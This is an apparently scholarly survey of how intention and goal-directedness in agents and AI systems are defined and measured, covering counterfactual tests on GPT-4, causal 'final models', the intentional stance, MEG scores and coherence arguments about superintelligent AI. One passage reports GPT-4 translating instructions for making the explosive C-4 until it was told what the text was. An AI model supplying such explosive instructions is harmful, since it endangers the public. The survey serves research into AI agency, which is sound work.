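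This matches what most people would say about the two programs. Strictly, though, the test on the first program shows only that getting the coin wasn't enough of a reason by itself. Ward and colleagues admit that checking every combination of outcomes, as their definition requires, isn't feasible in practice. The test also doesn't show that the first program intended to reach the end of the level. To show that, someone would have to guarantee that it would reach the end and see whether it acted differently.

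They then tried the definition on GPT-4, a language model since replaced by much stronger ones. They described a situation to it, changed the description so that some outcome was already certain, and checked whether the meaning of its answer changed.

In one case, a user thought they were having a heart attack and asked whether to chew aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 told them to chew the aspirin unless they were allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 intended the user to get medical help.

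In another experiment, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". Asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user suggested a banana, it stopped hinting and agreed. When the user suggested an apple, it kept hinting, so it had not been trying to make the user say "apple". In a further version, GPT-4 learned that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first tried to get the user to say "monkey", then moved on to "banana" once that worked. This is what one would expect if getting the user to say "monkey" were an instrumental goal.

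Each of these demonstrations uses a single conversation, and Ward and colleagues note that small differences in wording can change a language model's answers. It also isn't obvious that GPT-4 changed its policy. A policy covers every situation, and the trained model stayed the same, so one could say that it followed one policy and gave different answers to different questions. Ward and colleagues count a change in the meaning of the answer as a change of policy. By the same standard, a thermostat would intend to warm the room, because it leaves the heater off when the room is already warm.

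In the last case, the test gave a result that Ward and colleagues doubt. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Its behaviour changed once the user's knowledge was certain, so under the definition it had intended the user to learn how to make C-4.

Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, in which case it didn't intend to teach anyone to make it. Or it may have already known, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm and less to being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have intended to teach the user. That inference seems hasty, since a translator can know what a text is for and still intend only to translate it.

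The test went wrong because the added sentence both made the outcome certain and told GPT-4 what the text was about. A control could separate these two effects by having the user mention that the text is about C-4 without claiming to know how to make it. If GPT-4 also refused in the control, the change in its behaviour in the original test would not be evidence of what it had intended the user to learn.

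## The argument that intention is not a causal variable

Compagno and Zennaro's objection to decision and utility variables starts from Anscombe, who denied that an intention is a cause standing beside the action.

Anscombe held that when we call an action intentional, we don't mention any extra feature it had at the time. To prove this, she supposed that there was such a feature, such as an event in the mind. When a man moves his arm at a pump, this event would have to determine what he is intentionally doing, for example exercising, pumping water or poisoning a household. But whether his movement pumps any water depends on the pump and the pipes, not on anything in his mind or muscles at that moment. It would be a lucky accident if the right inner event accompanied the right movement. She concluded that "intentional" belongs to a way of describing events, in which it makes sense to say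 that someone did one thing in order to bring about another.

*A Counterfactual View of Intention* (Compagno, 2024) gives two further arguments. First, causes come before their effects, but an intention seems to depend on an effect that hasn't happened yet. Second, a cause produces all its effects alike, but people intend only some of the effects of what they do, as when they smoke for the pleasure and not for the lung damage.

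Davidson agreed that we need this way of describing events, but he didn't think it followed that intentions aren't causes. Larry wanted both a haircut and a cream soda, and on Davidson's view he went to the barber for the haircut if wanting a haircut made him go. This view also answers both of Compagno's arguments. A smoker's desire for pleasure exists before the smoking, so the cause doesn't have to come after its effect. The desire is still a desire for pleasure even though it also leads to lung damage.

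One could reply that we can tell what Larry went for without examining his mental states. He would have stayed at home if Gus had stopped cutting hair, but not if Gus had run out of cream soda. Davidson could accept this and still disagree about what makes it true.

### Four places for an intention

Compagno and Zennaro's main example is a house with a heater. The model has three variables, the weather W, the heater H and the room temperature T. Arrows run from W and H to T, and none connects W and H. In records collected from the house, the room is always warm, and the heater is on whenever the weather is cold and off whenever the weather is warm. The model can't explain this pattern because it treats the heater and the weather as independent.

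If a tenant is controlling the heater, a modeller could represent the tenant's intention in four ways:

- As outside noise. The heater comes on at random, as often as the weather is cold. This gets the frequency right but not the timing. If half of all days are cold, the heater will be off on half of the cold days.
- As an ordinary variable I, which depends on the temperature and controls the heater. The arrows then form a loop from T to I to H and back to T.
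- As a variable spread over time. The intention now depends on the temperature a moment ago, which removes the loop, but researchers need measurements from several moments.
- As an operator on the whole model. The model of the house stays as it is, and the tenant is a change made to it.

Compagno and Zennaro compare these options on seven requirements:

| Requirement | Outside noise | Ordinary variable | Spread over time | Operator |
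|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps a model without the agent, on which different agents could act | no | no | no | yes |
| Shows which state the agent responds to | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Shows what the agent aims at | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Explains data that the causal model can't | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Separates intended effects from side effects | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Has no causal loops | yes | no | yes | yes |
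| Needs no measurements over time | yes | yes | no | yes |

The operator's perfect score is less impressive because Compagno and Zennaro chose the requirements and specified an operator in the full wording of the first one. The idea behind that requirement is still reasonable. A house works the same way whoever lives in it, so one model of it should work for both a tenant who wants to be warm and one who wants to keep his wine cool.

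### How the operator works

An ordinary intervention can fix the heater at "on". An intentional intervention sets the heater according to what the temperature would have been without the agent. Compagno and Zennaro write this as do\*(H\* = f(T)), and it works as follows:

1. Take the model of the house without an agent. It gives the temperature T that the room would have if nobody touched the heater.
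2. Make a copy, with variables W\*, H\* and T\*. The copy shares the original's outside chance events, so the weather is the same in both.
3. In the copy, replace the heater's equation with H\* = f(T). In their simulation, the rule f turns the heater on if T would be below 0.5, and off otherwise.
4. Work out the resulting temperature T\* from W\* and H\*.

The original and the copy together form a "structural final model", where "final" refers to ends. Researchers observe only the starred variables. The change has already happened in what they observe, so they have to imagine the world without it, whereas an ordinary counterfactual involves imagining a change to what happened. The model has no loops because arrows run only from the original to the copy.

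The simulation sets T to W + H, plus a tiny amount of noise. Without the agent, W and H are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. That gives four equally likely cases:

| Weather | Heater without the agent | Room without the agent | Heater with the agent | Room with the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cold | off | cold | on | warm |
| cold | on | warm | off | cold |
| warm | off | warm | off | warm |
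| warm | on | warm | off | warm |

In the model with the agent, the heater is on in half of the cold-weather cases and in none of the warm ones. A statistical test on 10,000 simulated records detected this dependence on the weather, and found none in records from the model without the agent.

The second case is odd because the agent turns off a heater that would have kept the room warm. A quarter of all runs therefore end with a cold room. A tenant who wanted to be warm would leave the heater alone, but that rule depends on both the heater and the temperature, and under the operator, the agent can respond to only one variable. If the heater never comes on by itself, the room is always warm, as in the records the model was supposed to explain.

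Compagno and Zennaro assume that the agent acts much faster than outside conditions change, so the weather doesn't clear up while the agent is reaching for the switch. They also assume that the agent knows the true causal graph. Strictly, it needs to know more than the graph, since the arrows alone don't show how warm the room would get.

The assumption about knowledge excludes some real intentions. Compagno mentions someone who performs magic rites to stay healthy. The rites have no effect on health, so the person's intention can't be detected in the data. The definitions used by Ward and colleagues and by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner can handle this case because their models can represent the agent's beliefs.

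In return, the operator doesn't require the agent to be rational. The rule f can be any function, so researchers could in principle discover that someone smokes in order to damage their lungs. Researchers who start from what a sensible person would want might never consider that.

### Detecting an agent

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that if two things are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. Compagno (2023), in *Final models*, argues that a correlation can also be explained in terms of ends, and that this explanation is compatible with the causal one.

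In the house, a dependence between the weather and the heater violates the Markov condition. Under this condition, once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything except its effects. The violation could mean that the graph is missing an arrow. If the graph is right, Compagno and Zennaro take the violation as a sign that someone is acting on the house. The agent sets the heater according to what the temperature would otherwise have been, which depends on the weather. Their appendix lists H\* and W\* as independent in the final model, but this contradicts their proof and must be a misprint.

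Finding no violation doesn't rule out an agent. An agent that sets the heater at random creates no dependence, though it may change how often the heater is on, and one that sets the heater exactly as it would have been anyway has no detectable effect. Anscombe raised a similar puzzle when she asked whether letting one's arm drop differs from lowering it at the speed at which it would fall.

### Finding out why someone smokes

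Once researchers assume that someone is acting, they can look for the aim by interfering with the effects. In Compagno and Zennaro's second simulation, the agent smokes if its pleasure would be above 1 without this rule. Without the rule, it would smoke half the time, and its pleasure would be above 1 with probability 0.69 if it smoked and 0.50 if it didn't. With the rule, it therefore smokes in about 60% of runs. Fixing lung damage at 0 doesn't change this figure, but fixing pleasure at 0 stops the smoking completely, so pleasure is the effect that the agent responds to.

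But responding to pleasure isn't the same as smoking to get it. If we fix pleasure at 2, the rule makes the agent smoke every time, even though the pleasure is now guaranteed. Anscombe pointed out two ways to contradict someone who does one thing to bring about another. We can tell them that the result won't happen even if they act, or that it will happen whether they act or not. The simulated smoker reacts correctly only to the first, while the simulated tenant reacts correctly only to the second and would keep turning on the heater in a room that nothing could warm.

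Both agents go wrong for the same reason. Someone who acts for an end compares what will happen if they act with what will happen if they don't, but f responds only to what would happen without the agent. A utility maximiser does make this comparison. The operator therefore identifies a variable that matters to the agent, but it doesn't fully represent what it means to aim at it.

Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, gives a more detailed recipe, using a model in which sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which makes them live longer. Sport also wins them medals. Suppose we think that people do sport to get fit. There are three kinds of rival explanation:

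- They may do it for the medals. We can ban them from competitions and see whether they carry on.
- They may do it to live longer. We could in theory make them smoke, which would cancel that benefit and leave them fit.
- They may do it to lose weight. We can't block the weight loss without also blocking fitness, so we block fitness itself with a diet that contains no protein. If they carry on, fitness wasn't the aim.

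An experiment that looks for a purpose would take away the medals and check whether people still do sport, whereas an ordinary causal experiment would stop people from doing sport and count their medals. This is a sensible way to look for a purpose, but it can fail when people have two reasons that are each sufficient. Athletes who would train for fitness alone or for medals alone will keep training if only one is removed, so researchers would wrongly conclude that they train for neither. Researchers would have to block both effects at once, and Compagno and Zennaro admit that testing every combination becomes impractical in larger models.

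### Storms and thermostats

A hidden common cause could easily be mistaken for an agent. Suppose storms bring cold weather and also cause a short circuit that turns on the heater. The heater will tend to be on when it is cold, though nobody is trying to keep warm. Compagno and Zennaro avoid this problem by assuming that the model leaves out no common causes, but researchers studying a real house rarely know whether that assumption holds.

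Beckers (2025) argues in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that, even in a deterministic world, there may be no realistic variables one could add to make the Markov condition hold. If so, a violation of the condition might be due to neither an agent nor an ordinary hidden cause.

How researchers select their data can have the same effect. Suppose they throw out every record of a cold room. In the remaining records, the heater is always on in cold weather, because otherwise the room would have been cold, but on only half the time in warm weather. Compagno and Zennaro's own simulation without an agent shows the same kind of dependence once the temperature is held constant.

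We can test for the short circuit by warming the room with a second heater during a storm. A tenant who wants to be warm will turn the first heater off, while the short circuit will keep it on.

A thermostat will turn the heater off too. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) shows that control systems can produce very high correlations between variables with no direct causal link, and almost none between variables with strong causal links. In a room that a thermostat keeps at 20 °C, the weather affects the room's temperature but hardly correlates with it, while correlating closely with the heater's output. If the researchers' graph leaves out the thermostat, they will find the same violation as with a tenant.

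Compagno accepts that final models alone can't establish whether something is an action. Researchers have to decide that first, and should call something an action only if they have no simpler explanation. The rule is sensible, but it makes detecting agents from data much less appealing. Kenton and colleagues' test does better here, since a tenant who found out that the heater now cooled the room would stop using it on cold days, while a thermostat would keep turning it on.

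### Whether an intention creates a loop

Compagno and Zennaro object that an ordinary variable for intention creates a loop, and they extend the objection to models with decision and utility variables, including Ward and colleagues'. The objection fails there because Ward and colleagues define their models as graphs without loops. In Bob's case, no arrow runs back from his utility to the fire. His utility matters to his decision because he chooses the policy with the highest expected utility, and the graph has no arrow for that choice.

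Kenton and colleagues do draw such arrows, but between rules rather than events. In their model of the mouse, an arrow runs from the rule that places the cheese to the mouse's rule for choosing a side, but none runs from eating the cheese to the choice that led to it. Their framework allows loops among rules but not among events, so no event causes an earlier one.

Even in the house, the loop appears only because T stands for two temperatures, the one the tenant expects and the one that results. If we give the expected temperature its own variable, arrows run from the weather to the tenant's forecast, from the forecast to the heater, and from the heater to the room. This model has no loop, needs no measurements over time and fits the records. The operator removes the loop similarly, by separating T from T\*. Compagno and Zennaro prove that, in a simple model with two time steps, a rule that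 responds to an earlier state is a special case of their operator.

The forecast also fills a gap in their account. A temperature that never occurs can't cause the tenant to turn on a heater, so the cause must be something in the tenant. A prediction of that temperature can be the cause, because a prediction is an ordinary event with causes and effects.

None of this refutes Anscombe, because the forecast alone doesn't make it true that the tenant is heating the room, which also depends on the heater, the house and the rule f. But f is a fact about the tenant, and it can change. After a large heating bill, the tenant may decide to put up with the cold. The bill has then changed f, and the change in f keeps the heater off on days when it would have been on. Kenton and colleagues would include f in the model as a variable, and it is hard to see why Compagno and Zennaro shouldn't do the same.

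## The goal as an observer's best description of behaviour

A tenant who keeps a room warm can behave just like a thermostat. Dennett thought an observer should describe such systems in whichever way best predicts their behaviour. In what he called the physical stance, the observer predicts a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

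*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "it turns on the heater below 20 °C" and "it wants the room at 20 °C" are about equally simple. The intentional stance is much more useful for a game-playing computer. The network that picks moves in the Go program AlphaGo is a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot about how the program plays.

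Dennett's main argument for the intentional stance was that it reveals patterns that a purely physical description would leave out. In *True Believers* (1981), he imagined a Martian who can predict everything on Earth by tracking particles. A woman answers the phone, and her side of the conversation makes it clear that her husband will pick up some wine and bring his boss home to dinner within the hour. A human who overhears this can predict that a car will soon arrive with two people and a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by an enormous calculation and can't see how the human did it. The wine would still have arrived if the particles had moved in countless other ways, such as along other roads or to other shops.

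Critics object that a goal isn't real if it exists only because it helps an observer. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, read the intentional stance in roughly this way, as denying that there is an observer-independent truth about whether a system is goal-directed. Dennett's answer, in *Real Patterns* (1991), was more moderate. Observers who choose to take the stance don't decide whether it works. He held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing, even if nobody ever finds that description. He also compared beliefs to centres of gravity. Nobody could find a chair's centre of gravity by taking the chair apart, but statements about where it is can be true or false, and the chair tips over if it isn't above the legs.

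Dennett's view is a good answer to the charge that goals are made up, but it implies that a goal can be real without having one correct value. He accepted that two observers could find different patterns in the same person's behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there might be no further fact about which observer was right.

Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, leaves even more to the observer. A slime mould, which has no brain, finds the shortest path through a maze to food, and finds the next best path if researchers cut the first. Control theorists explain this by feedback in each of its tubes, and some biologists by many small goals pursued locally, while cognitive scientists tend to deny that the mould is an agent. Hallgren concludes that calling something an agent compresses its behaviour for a particular predictive purpose, rather than identifying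 a property it has. But the choice of model isn't entirely up to the observer, because the models also differ on factual questions that experiments can settle, such as whether the mould can learn from one maze how to solve another.

### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice of stance into a calculation. They compare two kinds of hypothesis about a system. A "device" follows a rule that maps what it has just sensed and done to its next action. An "agent" acts to maximise some function, though it may make mistakes. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

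P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons and takes a best step most of the time, with every error rate equally likely beforehand. Under the device hypotheses, each move depends only on the triangle's last move and on what is directly in front of it, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules.

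The table gives −ln of the probability that each kind of hypothesis assigned to the path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

| Path | Device | Agent | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
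| Heads for one balloon, then switches to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The straight path to the magenta balloon makes the triangle about 940 times more likely to be an agent than a device. The clumsy path to the blue balloon is even stronger evidence of an agent, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple rule would rarely get there. For the path that switches balloons, Orseau and colleagues had to let the agent change its goal from time to time. With a fixed goal, the agent hypothesis scored 92.1, worse than the device hypothesis.

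The random path is classified as a device with a probability of 92%, but neither hypothesis predicts it well. The device hypothesis is favoured only because wanting a balloon explains the path even worse. The wall-follower might also have done better as an agent if the list of goals had included avoiding walls.

To avoid picking hypotheses by hand, an observer could include every computable one and give shorter programs more weight. But Orseau and colleagues point out that a device can be a program that contains a planner and a goal, so the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of the planner. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, though the framework does not penalise agents for planning, so everything might then look like an agent. To compensate, they propose doubling the penalty for the length of the goal. How agent-like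 a system looks therefore depends partly on how the observer penalises planning.

A forum post, *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin*, proposes a related measure. An agent's "telos" is roughly the length of the shortest program for its behaviour minus the length of the simplest utility function that the behaviour maximises, with a penalty if many other behaviours would maximise it too. A calculator has almost no telos, because its goal of giving the right answers is as complicated as its behaviour. A machine that makes as many paperclips as possible is supposed to have a lot, with humans somewhere in between. The planner is also a problem for this measure. If a short general-purpose planner is enough to run the paperclip machine, then the planner and the goal together are a short program for its behaviour, and most of the telos disappears.

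### Reading beliefs into a machine

Prediction isn't the only possible test. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, assume that the observer already knows how a machine works, and ask whether its internal states can consistently stand for beliefs. The machine receives inputs, moves between internal states and gives an output that depends only on its present state. The observer invents a decision problem with hidden states and rewards, and assigns a belief to each internal state, meaning a probability for each hidden state. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

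- When an input moves the machine to a new internal state, the belief for that state is the one Bayes' rule gives, starting from the old belief.
- In every internal state, the machine's output is the best action given the belief for that state.

One of their machines has a number between 0 and 1 as its internal state, which the observer reads as the probability that a hidden variable equals 1. If the machine is at 0.5 and receives a certain input, its own rule moves it to 0.648. In the decision problem, the hidden variable will next equal 1 with probability 0.45, and this input has a probability of 0.9 if it does and 0.4 if it doesn't. Bayes' rule gives:

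0.45 × 0.9 / (0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.4) = 0.648

So the machine updates its number exactly as a rational believer would, but the belief need not be true. The decision problem may not resemble the machine's real surroundings at all, and the machine never receives the rewards.

The test is strict in that it excludes any machine whose updates only approximate Bayes' rule. But it is also very lenient, because any deterministic machine passes if the observer invents a world that copies the machine's internal state and rewards whatever output the machine gives in that state.

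### A goal for every deterministic system

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They describe a system only by what it would do after any history of inputs and outputs, ignoring its internal states. The observer invents an environment with a success signal that the system doesn't receive. The system's goal is to maximise the probability of at least one success. If its behaviour is optimal in that environment, the observer may attribute to it the beliefs and the goal that the environment represents. The observer has to attribute the two together, because the environment defines both.

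Every system has at least one interpretation of this kind, if only a trivial one in which nothing it does affects success. McGregor and colleagues show that some choice of beliefs and goal makes a system's behaviour the only optimal one if and only if the system is deterministic. A system that acts randomly is a mixture of deterministic ones, and if the mixture is optimal, so is each of them, which means the random behaviour is not the only optimal one. For a deterministic system, the observer can always invent an environment in which a single departure from its actual behaviour makes success impossible. For example, an observer could interpret a falling stone as believing that if it leaves its parabola, it can never succeed.

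In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), the companion paper containing their proofs, McGregor, timorl and Virgo say that their work calls into question whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. That would follow if all attributions were equally good. But Orseau and colleagues can give little weight to a goal that merely copies out the stone's path, because the goal's description is no shorter than the path itself. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions, and suspect that the limits on what real agents can compute and remember may provide a way to do so.

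The framework's rule for updating the attributed beliefs can differ from Bayes' rule. Suppose that a system's goal is to succeed at least once. It has a 0.9 probability of succeeding on its first step and entering room X. Otherwise it fails and enters room Y. It can't tell the rooms apart. On the next step, button A brings success in X and button B brings success in Y. By Bayes' rule the system is probably in X, but pressing A there gains nothing because it has already succeeded. Pressing B raises the chance of at least one success from 0.9 to 1. To make sense of pressing B, the observer can update the system's beliefs as if it had learned that it hadn't succeeded yet, which makes it certain that it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", and prove that if a system's behaviour was optimal for the original beliefs and goal, its later behaviour is optimal for the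 ones updated in this way.

The observer could instead change the goal so that only the first success counts. Ordinary Bayesian updating then works. The system believes that it is probably in X, but it has nothing left to gain there, so it presses B in case it is in Y. This description predicts exactly the same behaviour as the one in which the system is sure it is in Y. Dennett thought that this kind of disagreement between observers might have no answer.

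The updating rule can fail for systems with limited memory. In a simple version of a classic problem, a driver wants the second of two exits that look the same, but can't remember whether he has already passed one. If he always turns off, he takes the first exit, and if he never does, he misses both. Without memory, his single best policy is to toss a coin at each exit, which gives him a one-in-four chance of taking the second. So a goal can determine random behaviour once the observer allows for an agent's limits. But McGregor and colleagues show that in a problem like this, no beliefs that update by value-laden filtering fit the driver.

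### Scoring the mouse

MacDermott and colleagues replace the choice between agent and device with a score they call maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Suppose a mouse sees which side the cheese is on and goes towards it 80% of the time. If the mouse is assigned a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it, MEG measures how well the hypothesis that it is after the cheese predicts what it does.

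A perfect cheese-seeker would never go the wrong way, but a mouse can want cheese and still make mistakes. So MacDermott and colleagues model cheese-seekers at every level of competence. For each expected utility that a mouse could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything else about the mouse. For a single decision, these policies all have the same form:

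probability of an action ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The number β measures how reliably the mouse picks the better action. At 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it becomes almost certain to choose the better one. If β is negative, it favours the worse one. MEG is the average improvement over random guessing for whichever β predicts the mouse best:

MEG = average of [ln(probability the model gives the action) − ln(1 / number of actions)]

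The best β for this mouse is ln 2, which gives a move towards the cheese a probability of 0.8 in the model. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two actions.

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a very large negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly. The equal scores make some sense, since a mouse is as unlikely to miss the cheese every time by accident as to find it every time. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative whenever a policy does worse than chance.

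Doubling every utility leaves the MEG score unchanged, since half the β then gives the same policy. A simpler method that fixes β at 1 would give a mouse that always finds the cheese an average log-probability of −0.13 with utilities of 1 and −1, but −0.018 with utilities of 2 and −2. MEG is 0 for any outcome the agent can't affect. Its maximum grows with the number of decisions and options, because a longer task gives the observer more chances to collect evidence.

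If an agent's actions affect an outcome only through some earlier set of variables, the agent scores at least as high on goal-directedness towards those variables as towards the outcome. For example, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's events, and can influence them only through tomorrow's, must also be goal-directed towards tomorrow's. This helps observers who can't wait a week, but it also means that a high score doesn't show whether the agent wants something for its own sake.

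If the observer doesn't know the utility function, MEG is the highest score of any function in a chosen class. For example, the observer might suspect that a recommender program is trying to change its users' tastes but not know in what direction.

### Computing the score

For a Markov decision process, MacDermott and colleagues compute MEG as follows:

1. Pick a starting value of β.
2. Work backwards from the last step and give each action a value. This is the expected utility it brings at once plus a smoothed maximum, (1/β) × ln Σ exp(β × value), over the actions available next.
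3. Turn these values into a policy with the exponential formula.
4. Compare the expected utility of this model policy with that of the real one. If the real agent does better, raise β, and if it does worse, lower β.
5. Repeat until they match, and then compute the score.

The mouse has an expected utility of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model with β near 0 has an expected utility near 0, so the algorithm raises β until the model also reaches 0.6, at β = ln 2. There is only one peak, so the algorithm can't get stuck at a wrong value. When the utility function is unknown, the algorithm adjusts it too, for example by training a neural network. It can then get stuck, so the result is only a lower bound.

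They tried both versions in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row. The wind blows the agent one extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The goal is worth 10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

In one experiment, they made the agent depart from its best policy more and more often. With no mistakes, it scored 37.8 for the true utility function. With a 10% error rate, it scored only 2.4, a surprisingly large drop, and 26.1 for the best function the algorithm could find. At 40%, the two scores were 0.5 and 6.2, and from 70% on they were close to 0. The first drop was probably so large because the model gives serious mistakes a low probability, whereas these agents made mistakes as often beside the cliff as anywhere else. An agent may therefore score low only because its mistakes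 follow a different pattern from the one the model assumes.

In the other experiment, the agent always followed an optimal policy, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG, true utility function | MEG, best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A bigger goal is easier to reach, so more policies do well and reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to. This is why the score for the true utility function fell as the goal grew, apart from a small rise at the end. The score for the best function found by the search stayed high because the agent kept heading for the nearest goal squares, as if it wanted only those. With a single goal square, the best function found scored lower than the true one, which shows that the search can miss a better function.

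MacDermott and colleagues accept that MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour provides, not how strongly the agent wants something. A mouse in a room full of cheese, for example, would score low however much it wanted cheese.

The score also depends heavily on which variables the observer picks. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions, much as every deterministic system is uniquely optimal for some goal in McGregor and colleagues' framework. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore tell us little. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the actions out of the target variables. If the agent pursues something the observer didn't think to measure, the score may be far too low. Rajcic and Søgaard see such dependence on the observer's choices as a reason to give up on objective measurement, but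 MacDermott and colleagues conclude only that a low score doesn't prove there is no goal.

MEG also covers only the situations that the agent meets, so in CoinRun it can't distinguish running to the coin from running to the end of the level if the coin is always at the end. Kenton and colleagues' test can distinguish them, but it requires researchers to decide beforehand which variables represent the rules of the game, and it gives only a yes-or-no answer.

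### Two other ways to grade intention

The intention quotient in Cano Córdoba's thesis comes from an earlier paper about autonomous systems that cause harm. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, compare the probability P that a policy leads to some outcome with the highest and lowest probabilities that any reasonable policy could give it:

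intention quotient = (P − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

They call the denominator of this fraction the scope of agency because it measures how much difference the agent could make. For the mouse that sees the cheese, the scope of agency is 1, so the fraction equals how often the mouse goes the right way.

| Goes towards the cheese | MEG | Intention quotient |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0.69 | 0 |
| 20% of the time | 0.19 | 0.2 |
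| 50% of the time | 0 | 0.5 |
| 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.8 |
| always | 0.69 | 1 |

The quotient therefore distinguishes a mouse that seeks cheese from one that avoids it. In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues count a quotient of at least 0.75 as evidence of intention and at most 0.25 as evidence against it, but only if the scope of agency is at least 0.5. A mouse on slippery ice that can only vary its chance of getting the cheese between 0.30 and 0.70 has a scope of 0.40, so they would draw no conclusion even if it always made the better choice.

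Their main example is a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. For one driving program, the quotient averaged 0.73 over the moments before the collision, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, because the car could do little by then. The researchers therefore varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and the truck. Over 21 scenarios, the quotient averaged 0.84 and the scope reached 0.50, so they concluded there was evidence of intention. Another program's quotient was 0.14, which is evidence against intention. A third program's quotient was still about 0.53 after 100 scenarios, and they drew no conclusion about it.

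"Intention" seems too strong a word for what the method found in the first program. A reckless car that ignores pedestrians because it is in a hurry may also come close to the highest possible risk of hitting one. Someone could distinguish recklessness from intention by moving the pedestrian out of the car's path and seeing whether the car follows. Cano Córdoba and colleagues claim only incomplete evidence, partly because they don't know what the agent believes.

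Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, try to recognise intentional action without naming any outcome. They take five features from neuroscience and give each a measure from information theory:

- Conflict: the agent's surroundings leave its next action uncertain.
- Control: the agent acts as it does despite events that made the action less likely, like someone who walks to work past a $20 bill on the ground.
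- Memory: the agent's past actions help to predict its next one.
- Endogeny: no single event predicts the next action.
- Complexity: events predict the next action together, in a way that none of them does alone.

For the mouse, MEG falls as conflict rises. The mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time has a conflict of 0.50, in the same units as MEG, and its MEG is 0.69 − 0.50 = 0.19. The mouse that never misses has no conflict, and the position of the cheese alone predicts everything it does, so on these measures its behaviour looks like a reflex. That may be right, since a reflex could send a mouse to cheese it can see, but it means that the most goal-directed mouse by MEG is among the least intentional on these measures.

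Pandžić and colleagues haven't yet tested the measures on data. They list the scores they expect from four kinds of agent, and one of these scores doesn't fit their own formula. They expect an agent that acts at random to score low on endogeny, but no event predicts what such an agent will do next, so it should meet that condition perfectly. None of the five measures identifies a goal. Even if the mouse scored high on all of them, an observer wouldn't know whether it had gone right to get the cheese.

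## Whether behaviour can settle which goal an agent has

Take any policy, however pointless, and score the agent at every step by whether it does what the policy prescribes after the history so far:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy might take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

For any policy, we can define a utility function that assigns 1 to histories consistent with that policy and 0 to all others. An agent that follows the policy always scores 1, the maximum, so every policy maximises some utility function over histories.

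The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this construction in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) to attack a common argument about superintelligent AI. The argument starts from theorems showing that if an agent departs from expected utility theory, some other strategy beats its own. A superintelligent agent would correct any such failing that humans could spot, so it would look to us like a utility maximiser, and utility maximisers are supposed to be dangerous. Shah accepts that it would look like one but denies that we can infer anything about its goals from this. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that awards a point per twitch, and nobody can exploit it. The robot might even be intelligent, in the sense that it predicts the future accurately, though its predictions never affect what it does. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a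 robot, but this follows from facts about the people who build robots and not from any coherence theorem.

One reply is to penalise complicated utility functions. This works against a long table of random actions, whose utility function is as long as the table, but not against the twitching robot, because "one point per twitch" is about as short as a goal can be. The robot's policy is just as short, however, which is why Orseau and colleagues compare the goal with a simple rule for the same behaviour.

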